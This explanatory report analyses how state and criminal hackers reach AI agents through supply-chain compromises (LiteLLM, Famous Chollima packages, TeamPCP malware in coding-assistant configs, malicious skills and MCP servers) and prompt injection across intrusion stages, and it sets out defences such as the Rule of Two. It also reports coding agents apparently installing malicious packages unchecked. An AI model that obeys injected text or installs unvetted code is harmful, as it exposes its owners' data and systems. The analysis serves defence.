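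Google calls the thieves UNC6395, a label for activity it hasn't tied to a known group. An FBI alert in September 2025 described UNC6395 as a cybercriminal group. People using the ShinyHunters name claimed the theft, but Google said at the time that it had no compelling evidence of a connection. State spies could use the same tokens to read customer records, and they would have no reason to extort the victims afterward.

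The theft spread so widely because one supplier held tokens for all its customers. An intruder who robs the purchasing agent's maker may get every customer's contracts, rather than the one company's contracts they would get by hijacking the agent. Having the tokens tied to one supplier also made the first response easier. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens, which shut the thieves out of every connected Salesforce account at once. Changing employees' passwords might not have stopped them, because the tokens work without passwords.

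The stolen records included support requests, into which customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys. Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it, found 104 of its access tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign that anyone had used them.

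## How do software supply-chain attacks reach AI agents?

Intruders stole data from Drift's customers by stealing the tokens their supplier held for them. Intruders can also reach victims through tampered software, such as the copy of Homebrew used in the Binance theft. AI agents depend on several kinds of outside software that older programs didn't need, and some agents choose part of it themselves.

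### Why spies favour suppliers

The best-known case is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors large organisations' networks. In 2020, Russian state hackers inserted malicious code into Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and sent out as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. The White House later said the hackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of those customers. The United States blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft now calls the group Midnight Blizzard.

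The tampered updates gave the hackers a way into many organisations, and they chose their victims from among these afterwards. They left almost all the others alone, which helped keep the operation hidden for about nine months. Criminals would have found it harder to ignore thousands of victims who might pay. A spy who wants one ministry's files may also find it easier to break into a small software company than into the ministry.

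### What an agent adds

The purchasing agent runs on ordinary software, such as an operating system and a database, and an intruder could tamper with any of it. It also depends on some things that the company's older programs don't use, and a coding agent depends on more:

- Model-access libraries pass the agent's requests to a model and bring back the answers. They often hold the company's keys to AI services.
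- Connectors each come with a description for the model to read, so a malicious one can attack through its text as well as its code.
- Skills often come from strangers.
- Project instruction files tell a coding assistant how to work on a particular piece of software.
- Packages are bundles of ready-made code, which programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. A coding agent may search for a suitable package and install it without anyone having named it.

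Letting an agent choose its own packages is the biggest change. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code for *We Have a Package for You!* The share of recommended packages that didn't exist was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source models. Those models are now old, and current ones probably do better. A real package that suits the task perfectly can also be malicious.

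### A North Korean package in a trading agent

In April 2026, the security firm ReversingLabs reported that a malicious package had reached an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. It attributes the package to Famous Chollima, a North Korean state group. Cisco Talos, another security team, describes the group as posing as employers to trick job seekers into installing malware. The Hacker News (2026) also links the group to North Korea's fake IT workers. Famous Chollima is a different group from TraderTraitor.

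Famous Chollima published its packages in two layers. The first layer was bait that provided working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Each bait package depended on many others. Most of these were popular and harmless, but a few, which formed the second layer, contained malware that stole passwords and wallet keys. Anyone who installed the bait got the malware automatically. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025, the group published the same code under a new name that day. The bait stayed online and kept its reputation. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

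On 28 February 2026, a change to the trading agent's code added one of the bait packages. The record of the change lists Claude Opus as co-author, which shows that Claude took part but not who chose the package. The developer may have asked for it by name, or Claude may have found it and the developer may have accepted the suggestion without looking. ReversingLabs doesn't report who approved the change or whether anyone reviewed it. It summarizes the incident as a coding agent adding the package, which is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence.

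A reviewer might have missed the malware anyway, because the package named in the change contained none and the reviewer would have had to examine the packages it relied on. The project also seems to have been an entry in a hackathon, a short programming contest in which few people would take the time to check those packages. ReversingLabs explains how the malware could have given the group access to users' wallets, but doesn't identify anyone who lost money.

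An earlier case is better evidence of an agent choosing for itself. In January, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a site where AI agents discuss their work, that it had created a cryptocurrency. It later said that the same bait package had a function it needed. This is only the bot's own account, and Zora's human owner may have been more involved than the post suggests.

ReversingLabs concludes that the packages fooled coding agents more successfully than people. Two cases are too few to establish that, especially since programmers who install a bad package seldom post about it. Its argument about the group's intentions is stronger. The group gave the packages long documentation full of boasts about how well they worked, which might appeal to a model looking for a close match. It could also have tested the documentation on the same models before publishing it, as an intruder can with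 a prompt injection. The group evidently used models to write the packages, because one still contained a model's question about whether to also disguise the documentation "a bit".

### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, and neither attack required deceiving a model.

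The first compromise was a crime that began on 19 March, when a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a scanner that programmers use to look for weaknesses in their software. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM's automated build process downloaded Trivy without specifying a version. On 24 March, the build process ran the tampered version, which stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. The attackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM (2026).

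Even so, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the two versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Many build systems automatically fetch the newest version of a package, which may explain how so many organisations could have been exposed so quickly. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to others on tools from the security company Checkmarx, on npm packages and, three days later, on the Telnyx package.

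After the first compromise, LiteLLM built a new release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, as its *Security Update* (2026) describes. In the second compromise, attackers got past this process with the help of a credential that the company had given its own AI agents.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes a breach at a company that had an experimental platform on which agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. On 27 May, someone accidentally published the platform's master key. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file containing it and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the platform and found the GitHub token the agents were using. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and nobody had restricted it, so the intruder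 could change any of the company's code.

The intruder also used this access to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to get a change to the release system approved through the normal process. When that failed, the intruder used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster. The intruder started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the device rule anyway.

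The malicious version came out at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed a little over an hour later and had PyPI freeze the release by 13:23, but didn't remove the copies packaged for servers until 14:20. LiteLLM's own system had built and signed the release, so customers who checked a copy's signature would, like SolarWinds' customers, have learned only that it came from the vendor.

Nobody has publicly identified the October intruder. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a count of about 49,000 downloads by the cloud security company Wiz. One organisation's build system can download a package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the intruder was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Wiz said this matched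 a common crime in which thieves run AI services at somebody else's expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

The token is the most relevant detail for companies that run agents. An agent that only proposes changes needs little more than permission to propose them. If LiteLLM had limited its agents' token to proposing changes to a few projects, the intruder could still have entered the platform with the forgotten master key, but couldn't have used the token to take over the company's releases.

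### TeamPCP and coding assistants

Google, which calls TeamPCP UNC6780, and the police both treat it as a criminal group. In August 2026, Australian authorities charged two Perth men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were "principal participants" in the group. The charges include dealing with the proceeds of crime, according to Martin (2026) in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that the group's victims included businesses that were later extorted. The case had not been tried, but nothing in the allegations suggests that a government directed the group.

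TeamPCP uses each software compromise to carry out more, according to a description by the journalist Andy Greenberg quoted in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026). The group plants malware in a tool that programmers use. Some of those programmers write other tools, and the malware steals their publishing credentials, which the group uses to plant malware in those tools too. The group automated part of this process with a self-spreading program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud.

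The group sought credentials held by AI systems, but it also used coding assistants themselves in its attacks. According to Mitchell, Google found that the group's malware hid files in the assistants' folders and changed their settings to get them to run the group's programs. Tenable studied a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, that searched infected computers for the configuration files of at least seven coding tools. It altered each file so that the malware ran again whenever the programmer started an AI session.

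This is a form of persistence, and it can work without manipulating the model, because the software around the model runs the malware at startup. If a company removes the infected package but overlooks the assistant's configuration, the malware may reinfect the company's systems the next time the assistant starts. Programmers are also used to assistants creating files and running commands, so they may not notice when malware does the same. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google thought the malware was using this "noise" to avoid detection.

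A malicious package can also install its own connector. Endor Labs found npm packages that installed a rogue MCP server in coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, and then used it for prompt injection. Advice to install connectors only from trusted companies wouldn't help here, because the programmer never chose the connector. Having the assistant refuse any connector that isn't on a list its owner controls would help, provided that malware on the computer can't edit the list.

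A state group with TeamPCP's access could gain more from it than TeamPCP did. The malicious LiteLLM versions may have reached thousands of organisations, and a spy could pick out a ministry or an arms company and ignore the rest, as the SolarWinds hackers did. Stolen cloud keys might give the spy access to the target's files. If the target also ran its agents through a compromised gateway, the spy might read the contracts and emails sent through it to the model, which could be more valuable than the keys.

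But the spy would have to be much harder to detect. TeamPCP's malware stole from everyone at once, and the malicious LiteLLM versions lasted 40 minutes. The compromised SolarWinds updates lasted months, partly because their malicious code waited before acting and then did very little on most machines.

A state group may not need to compromise a supplier itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals. A state group could buy them through an intermediary. Someone published the source code of one version of Shai-Hulud in May, and Google expects other hackers to copy TeamPCP's methods. A state group that used the code would look like a criminal group, at least at first.

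### How many skills and connectors are malicious

In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported malicious skills for the personal agent OpenClaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the skills contained hidden routines for running programs, downloading more malware or stealing files. If the consultant from the earlier example installed one to file expenses, the skill could do these things with whatever access the consultant had given OpenClaw. Google described the method as opportunistic and did not attribute it to a state group.

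Published estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. A high estimate comes from the security firm Koi Security, which in early 2026 audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and judged 341 of them (12 percent) malicious. It traced 335 of those to a single campaign. The audit covered one young marketplace during an attack, so it is weak evidence about skills in general.

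*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules and a language model to scan 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. It found at least one security weakness in 26.1 percent of them, and patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2 percent. A later paper by Liu and colleagues, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, examined 98,380 skills, checked how suspicious ones behaved, and confirmed 157 (about 0.16 percent) as malicious.

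Someone who picks ten skills at random has about a 72 percent chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi's rate, and about a 1.6 percent chance at the later paper's rate. People don't pick at random, though, and a campaign that pushes its skills up the search results could reach many more users than these averages suggest. The lower rate is probably a fairer guide to established marketplaces, but it counts only confirmed cases, so it misses malicious skills that behave well during testing. The 26.1 percent figure measures something different, since an honest author can write a skill that handles passwords carelessly, and a thief could still exploit that carelessness.

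*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) reports automated checks of 1,899 open-source connectors, known as MCP servers. The checks found ordinary security flaws in 7.2 percent of the servers. They also found signs of "tool poisoning", or suspicious instructions in the description that the model reads, in 5.5 percent of the servers tested for it. A scanner can mistake an oddly worded description for a malicious one, so the share with malicious authors is likely to be lower than 5.5 percent.

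ClawHub now uses VirusTotal to scan every published skill. The scan looks at what the code does, then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This should remove the crudest attacks, and it makes the 12 percent figure out of date. But a state group would need only one skill to pass, and it could test it on similar scanners before publishing.

### Whether agents make the problem worse

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google thinks AI assistants have sped up programming and so have probably reduced scrutiny of outside packages. This is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. Scrutiny was already low, since few programmers have ever read the code of the packages they install, let alone the packages those rely on. The SolarWinds attack fooled thousands of organisations, and AI played no part in it.

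Agents make supply-chain attacks worse in some ways. An agent can install a package seconds after finding it, when nobody is watching. Documentation that persuades one agent to install a malicious package may also persuade others built on the same model, whereas programmers at different companies are less likely to all make the same mistake.

On the other hand, software can check every package an agent wants to install, which no team of people would do. Suppose a team without agents adds 20 packages a month and its reviewers miss half of any malicious ones. If agents raise the number to 100 and the share of malicious packages stays the same, the team is no worse off as long as automated checks miss no more than one in ten of the malicious packages. These numbers are invented, but an automated check could plausibly do that well against known malware.

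The trading agent's case supports this. ReversingLabs had been detecting the malicious package since October 2025, more than four months before the change that Claude co-authored. In a demonstration, the company connected Google's Gemini to its database, and Gemini then advised against installing the bait package. ReversingLabs sells such checks, so it had an incentive to pick a flattering example. Still, a simple lookup before installation would probably have kept the malware out.

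New malware is harder to catch. Sonatype claims in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* that its automated tools blocked the March versions of LiteLLM within seconds of publication. If so, its customers were much safer than people who had to wait for PyPI to act. But this too is a vendor's account of its own product. Attackers also adapt to the checks. Famous Chollima moved its malware into compiled files, which models can't easily read. Mitchell reports that TeamPCP put text in its code to make AI scanners fail or skip the malicious part, much as UAC-0099 did with its request for help with a nuclear weapon.

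An easier check is to wait before installing new releases. A company that let its agents install only releases at least a day old would have avoided all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, because each was gone within hours. But waiting wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds updates or Famous Chollima's bait, which were online for months. It also delays security fixes, which would help attackers like those in Google's November case. The company would need to exempt urgent fixes and decide which ones qualify.

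Agents probably make supply-chain attacks easier if they can install whatever they like, but may make them harder if separate software checks each installation first. These checks matter most for coding agents, which often need new packages to do their work. The purchasing agent doesn't need to install anything to handle invoices, so its owner can remove its permission to do so without making it less useful.

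## Which stages of an intrusion does prompt injection make easier?

Prompt injection seems to help intruders most at the start of an intrusion, when they have to get in, and at the end, when they have to take something out. Between those stages, stolen passwords and ordinary malware usually look like better tools. The thieves who stole from Drift's customers and the intruders behind both LiteLLM compromises did not use prompt injection, and nobody has shown that the Binance hackers did.

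### A study of 36 attacks

Brodt and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the stages. They analysed 36 attacks on AI applications, dating from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a new kind of malware, which they call promptware.

One framework divides a prompt injection attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that the arms company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 for conventional intrusions. The stages are initial access, privilege escalation (getting the model to do something it would normally refuse), reconnaissance (finding out which data and tools it can reach), persistence, command and control, lateral movement and "actions on objective", such as taking documents or money.

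Attackers can skip stages or combine them. Reconnaissance comes later here than in a conventional intrusion, where hackers study the victim before breaking in.

None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages. In 2024, seven of 12 had four or five, and from the start of 2025 to January 2026, 15 of 21 had that many. No attack had more than five. The paper's abstract gives the total with four or more stages as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15, but its table of individual attacks lists 22. Fifteen is the figure for 2025 and 2026 alone. The 21 may come from a passage that reports two five-stage attacks in 2024, where the table lists three.

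Chance could easily explain the growth after 2024. If the 2024 proportion had stayed the same, about 12 of the 21 later attacks would have had four or more stages, three fewer than actually did. The change between 2023 and 2024 was bigger, but 2023 had only three attacks to compare with, and AI products were also changing. For example, attackers could not plant a false memory in ChatGPT until it had a memory feature.

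Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent attacks, and an elaborate attack is more likely to become prominent than a simple one that failed halfway. A company therefore can't use the 22 out of 36 figure to estimate how far a typical injection would get. Almost all the entries are researchers' demonstrations, and none is a known state operation. In the clearest case of financial loss, in November 2024, a person persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but this was part of a public game in which players competed to get the agent to release the money.

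The number of stages is also a poor measure of danger. Every attack in the table has a way in and a result, and all but three also required the attacker to overcome a refusal or some other control. A four-stage attack often has only one stage beyond these. EchoLeak has four because the attacker's email could wait in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. An attack on Devin, a coding agent, has only three, but most intruders would prefer its result, because it let a researcher run programs on the agent's machine and install remote-control malware.

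The table is more informative about which stages researchers have demonstrated. Persistence appears in 17 of the 36 attacks and lateral movement in 11, but command and control through prompts appears in only two and reconnaissance in one. Reconnaissance may be rare because researchers knew which product they were attacking and could write their instructions in advance.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI

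Besides ATT&CK, MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces it to 2020, when Microsoft and others helped create it under another name. ATLAS is broader than the kill chain because it also covers attacks on other kinds of AI, such as image classifiers.

MITRE ATLAS's coverage of agents is recent. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a September 2025 release with 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The release added agent techniques developed with the security firm Zenity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

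ATLAS can include techniques that no criminal or spy has used. MITRE labels each technique by the strength of the evidence. "Feasible" means it worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked against a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker used it. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, which could mislead readers into thinking all of them were crimes, when some were exercises by security researchers. A company that uses ATLAS to prioritize threats should filter techniques by MITRE's evidence labels.

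MITRE has also examined incidents involving OpenClaw, the personal agent that attackers targeted with malicious skills. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes a search for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on and which defenders might block to stop several attacks.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, by Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), says that ATLAS did not cover systems with multiple agents and tools. The same comparison gave Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven of the criteria Cisco had chosen. ATLAS already had some agent techniques by then and has gained more since, so the criticism is at least out of date.

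ATT&CK itself has started to cover AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October 2026 version with new AI-focused techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. That breach is a case of hackers using AI for their own work. Neither catalogue measures whether an attack through an agent is easier than the usual method, which is what a state group deciding what to try would care about most.

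### Comparing the stages

The table below compares prompt injection with conventional methods for a state group whose target runs agents. Brodt and colleagues treat avoiding detection as part of the other stages, but it has its own row here because the clearest state use of injected text is an example of it. "Harder" means only that prompt injection is the worse of the two methods, since an intruder can always use the conventional one instead.

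| Stage | Conventional method | Agent counterpart | Strongest evidence of injection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studying staff, suppliers and networks | An agent describes its own tools and data | Demonstration | Unknown |
| Initial access | Phishing, software flaws or stolen passwords | Text in something the agent reads | Crime | Easier |
| Privilege escalation | Stealing an administrator's credentials | An agent uses permissions the intruder lacks | Demonstration | Easier if the agent has broad permissions, otherwise unchanged |
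| Persistence | Hidden malware or lasting credentials | Text in stored documents or memories | Demonstration | Harder |
| Command and control | Malware that contacts the intruder's server | An agent keeps checking outside content for orders | Demonstration | Harder |
| Lateral movement | Stolen credentials and built-in programs | One agent passes the text to another | Demonstration | Unknown |
| Avoiding detection | Disguised malware and normal-looking activity | Text makes an AI scanner stop or misjudge a file | State, but with no known success | Unknown |
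| Taking data or money | Copying files or making fraudulent transfers | The agent sends the data or payment | Crime | Easier |

The two verdicts of "easier" for a crime rest mainly on one case, the Russian-speaking group that stole an AI vendor's production keys.

### Getting in and taking data out

A prompt injection can be very cheap to deliver. Brodt and colleagues include a demonstration in which researchers extracted customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. The researchers needed a domain that Salesforce's software already trusted, and they bought one for $5 after its registration had expired.

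A state group can afford much more than $5, so saving skilled labour probably matters more to it than saving money. Finding a new software flaw and writing a program to exploit it can take specialists weeks. An injection is mostly ordinary language, so groups that write persuasive phishing emails already have some of the necessary skills. They would still need to practise, and a working stolen password is more reliable than an injection.

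Prompt injection also makes it easier to steal information. A conventional spy who gets into a network has to find the right files, collect them and send them past any software that watches for sensitive data leaving the company. An agent can do the searching, and Brodt and colleagues found that in attacks on workplace assistants, the model often put the sensitive data into output that got past such software. In a December 2025 demonstration against Google's Gemini Enterprise, an attacker could make the assistant leak corporate data just by sharing a document or calendar invitation, without any employee clicking on anything.

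Attacks like this combine the first and last stages and skip most of the stages in between. They work much better for stealing a few documents that the agent can already open than for copying a whole archive, because the agent may retrieve only a little at a time and its owner may notice if it suddenly starts sending out a lot.

### The stages in between

"Privilege escalation" usually means that a hacker gains permissions they didn't have, such as an administrator's. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which makes a model willing to do more but gives it no new permissions. If the purchasing agent's account can't open the payroll system, jailbreaking the agent won't give it access. The intruder gains only if the agent's owner has already given it permissions that the intruder lacks, so whether prompt injection makes this stage easier depends more on the owner's choices than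 on the attacker's text.

Persistence and command and control look harder through an agent than through the dependable methods spies already have. The BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed hidden for more than a year on average, whereas an agent may never retrieve a planted memory. Such a memory could still be a useful backup, but few spies would want to depend on it alone.

An attack that relies on injection at every stage also has more chances to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stage works 50 percent of the time by injection and 90 percent by conventional means. Five injected stages would all succeed about 3 percent of the time, while one injected stage followed by four conventional ones would succeed about 33 percent of the time. The researcher who attacked Devin took roughly the second approach, using prompt injection to get in and conventional malware to stay in control.

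Lateral movement is harder to judge. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spread between email assistants. Its text made an assistant include a copy of it in outgoing emails, where the recipients' assistants would read it. One successful injection could therefore lead to many more. Another team showed that injected text could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, add a hidden weakness to a program. The weakness passed human review and could put the program's users at risk.

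A worm like this might be very useful to criminals who will take any victim, but spies would have less control over where it went, and every extra recipient might report it. The SolarWinds hackers avoided this problem by going no further into most of the networks they had infected. There is no real case of one agent infecting another, so whether such a worm would help state hackers is best treated as unknown.

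There is even less evidence about reconnaissance. Only one attack in the study made a model explore its surroundings. Alibaba Cloud's error messages included requests for similar information from agents, but there is no sign that any agent supplied it. State groups can also learn a lot about a target from public sources, with AI's help, before they interact with its agent.

Prompt injection can make reconnaissance harder when the intruder uses agents. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes deceptive text that defenders leave in their own systems to lead attackers' agents towards decoys and dead ends. In tests, it cut the agents' success by up to 91 percent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. If both figures come from the same test, the lower success rate explains only about an 11-fold increase, so each attempt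 must also have cost about twice as much, presumably because the agents wasted time on the decoys. These are the best results, and attackers who know about the method will try to adapt. But state groups that hand more of their work to agents will themselves be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Stealth and attribution

A successful injection can look like the agent's normal work, but almost anyone who finds the injected instruction can read what the attacker wanted. Disguised malware, by comparison, may take an analyst days to understand.

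The text of a prompt injection may reveal little about who wrote it. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, tried to stall AI scanners with a comment in a script designed to install MATCHBOIL, which The Hacker News describes as exclusive to that group. The comment alone would have been a much weaker clue, because other attackers had used the same sort of trick in June. Security firms were unsure who was behind the June attacks, since the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm was public by then.

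Investigators would still have other evidence, such as the account or website that delivered the text and the destination of any stolen data. A group that reuses a server from an earlier campaign could reveal its identity even if the text contains no clues about who wrote it. Prompt injection probably makes attribution somewhat harder, mainly by removing the need for custom malware, but state groups can already avoid custom malware by using the victim's own programs.

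### Do state groups need prompt injection?

A sceptic would say that state groups don't need prompt injection. Stolen credentials and unpatched devices already get them into well-defended organisations. In a talk on the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* conference, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argues that intruders have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that changing names and technologies make it look as if the methods are changing too.

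Conventional intrusions are also getting easier, so prompt injection has less of an advantage over them. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal who did this with a team of AI agents. A state group could presumably do the same. SecurityBrief Asia similarly concludes from Google's September findings that familiar techniques may arrive faster and on a larger scale, while the underlying tactics remain recognisable.

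Intruders can take over a company's AI services without deceiving a model. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google in which someone entered a victim's cloud account with an exposed GitHub token, which defenses against prompt injection would not have prevented. The intruder then switched on the company's AI services, rented computers and requested more graphics hardware at the victim's expense.

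Unpredictable model behaviour also makes it hard for an intruder to plan around a deadline, such as when a spy needs the other side's negotiating position by Friday. An injected text that worked in rehearsal may fail because the victim's agent has different instructions or because the developer has since updated the model. A stolen password can also stop working, but the spy can usually test it quietly beforehand.

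A failed prompt injection can also reveal much more about the intruder's purpose than a failed password attempt does. The developer who received Alibaba Cloud's messages could read exactly which details the company was asking for. A state group that sent a similar message to a ministry's agent would risk revealing its aims in the same way.

These arguments explain why the public record contains so few state cases, but they mostly compare prompt injection with methods that work against poorly protected victims. Some organisations have replaced passwords with physical security keys, patch their devices quickly and scan every attachment. A prompt injection sent by email needs no password and contains no malware for the scanner to find. If such an organisation connects an agent to its mailbox and archive, the agent may be the easiest way in.

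A single document containing a prompt injection can also affect everyone whose agent reads it, whereas a stolen password opens only one account. This matters less to a spy with one target than to a criminal, but it could help a group that wants information from a whole ministry and doesn't mind whose agent supplies it. If the injection fails, however, there are more copies of the text for someone to find.

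The argument about readable evidence holds only if someone reads the evidence. The Alibaba Cloud developer was watching the terminal when the text appeared, but people may never look at an email that an agent has processed and filed.

Donohue's observation describes what intruders have done so far, and most of them have had few well-connected agents to attack. It is still a good reason to expect slow change, because hackers tend to keep using a method until it stops working or something clearly better comes along. For most targets, neither has happened.

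State groups therefore don't need prompt injection, but some will probably find it worth using. It makes most sense for getting past one difficult point, such as a mailbox they can't get into any other way, before they return to conventional tools. Smaller states may not need it either, despite having fewer specialists, because AI has also made conventional hacking easier for them, as Google warned in September according to SecurityWeek. The target's defences are likely to affect the choice of method more than the size of the attacking state. If a ministry has weak passwords, intruders will probably use those even if its agent is also badly set up.

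## Which ways of deploying agents raise exposure to state hackers?

Whoever sets up an agent decides what it can read, what it can open and what it can do without asking for approval. These choices largely determine whether a successful prompt injection lets an intruder obtain a ministry's files or only makes the agent send an odd email reply. They matter most for people and organisations that a state group has reason to target.

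### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak its owner's data if it can see private data, read untrusted content (anything an outsider might have written), and send information out. This combination gives *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) its title. Copilot had all three capabilities in EchoLeak, the demonstration in which an outsider's email could make it leak an employee's files.

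Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route attackers used to get data out. But people also assemble their own agents from connectors made by different companies, and no vendor can protect them from the combination. If the consultant's assistant can already open private files, adding a web-browsing connector exposes it to untrusted content and gives it a way to send data out.

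It can be hard to recognise every route by which an agent could leak data. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration from May against Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images that loaded from outside servers, so opening one could give an attacker links to the user's files. Earlier, in January, researchers got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, even though it could contact only approved sites by default. The approved sites included Anthropic's own, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account.

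### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only stolen information. If an injected email gets the purchasing agent to pay a false invoice, the intruder doesn't need to see a single document. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third capability to include changing things. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

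- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The name comes from a rule for the Chrome browser's programmers. The browser's security team generally rejects features that combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privileges (Willison, 2025).

The purchasing agent and the consultant's assistant both have all three of Meta's properties. The table shows what happens if their owners remove one.

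| Property removed | Purchasing agent | Consultant's assistant | What an intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads messages only from approved suppliers | Reads messages only from known contacts | Write from a supplier's or contact's hacked account |
| Sensitive access | Answers general enquiries, with no access to contracts or payments | Researches trips in a browser with no saved logins | Make the agent give wrong answers |
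| Changes and outside communication | Drafts replies and payments for an employee to send | Drafts emails and bookings for the consultant to confirm | Get a person to approve something false |

Restricting the inputs works well against spam but poorly against state groups, which often break into mailboxes and could email the purchasing agent from a real supplier's account. Removing access to sensitive data is safest, but a purchasing agent that can't see contracts isn't much use. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to give up. Without it, the purchasing agent would still do most of its work, although its owner would also have to stop it from loading outside images and opening web addresses it has composed itself.

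Willison (2025), *New prompt injection papers*, objects that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts any system that matters to the user as sensitive, so such an agent could change only things that don't matter. Meta also relabelled the permitted combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but owners then have to know which of their systems matter. A company might consider its supplier list harmless, even though changing a bank account number in it could divert later payments.

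Meta allows an agent to switch combinations during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Memory can undermine this separation. If the purchasing agent saves a note from a stranger's email on Monday, the text can reappear on Friday in a session meant to contain no outside material. The owner should count saved memories as untrustworthy inputs unless somebody has checked them.

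The same problem arises when agents instruct one another. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails, another makes payments, and neither can do the other's job. Each follows the Rule of Two on its own. But if the email agent can tell the payment agent what to pay, the pair has all three properties, and an instruction injected into an email can reach the payment agent.

### Other features that raise exposure

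The evidence of increased exposure is strongest for long-lived and shared credentials, because thieves have already exploited them. The master key that LiteLLM's staff forgot to cancel still worked 136 days after they had accidentally published it. If it had expired automatically after 90 days, it would have been useless by late August, before the intruder used it in October. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a criminal who collected credentials for AI, cloud and payment services from tens of thousands of configuration files. The criminal broke in wherever possible, then concentrated on the most valuable victims, particularly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. A state group with the same credentials could prioritize victims by intelligence value.

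Unvetted add-ons also raise exposure. Criminals have already exploited them, including by publishing malicious skills on ClawHub. Even a legitimate add-on can raise exposure if it gives the agent the part of the trifecta it was missing: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to send data out.

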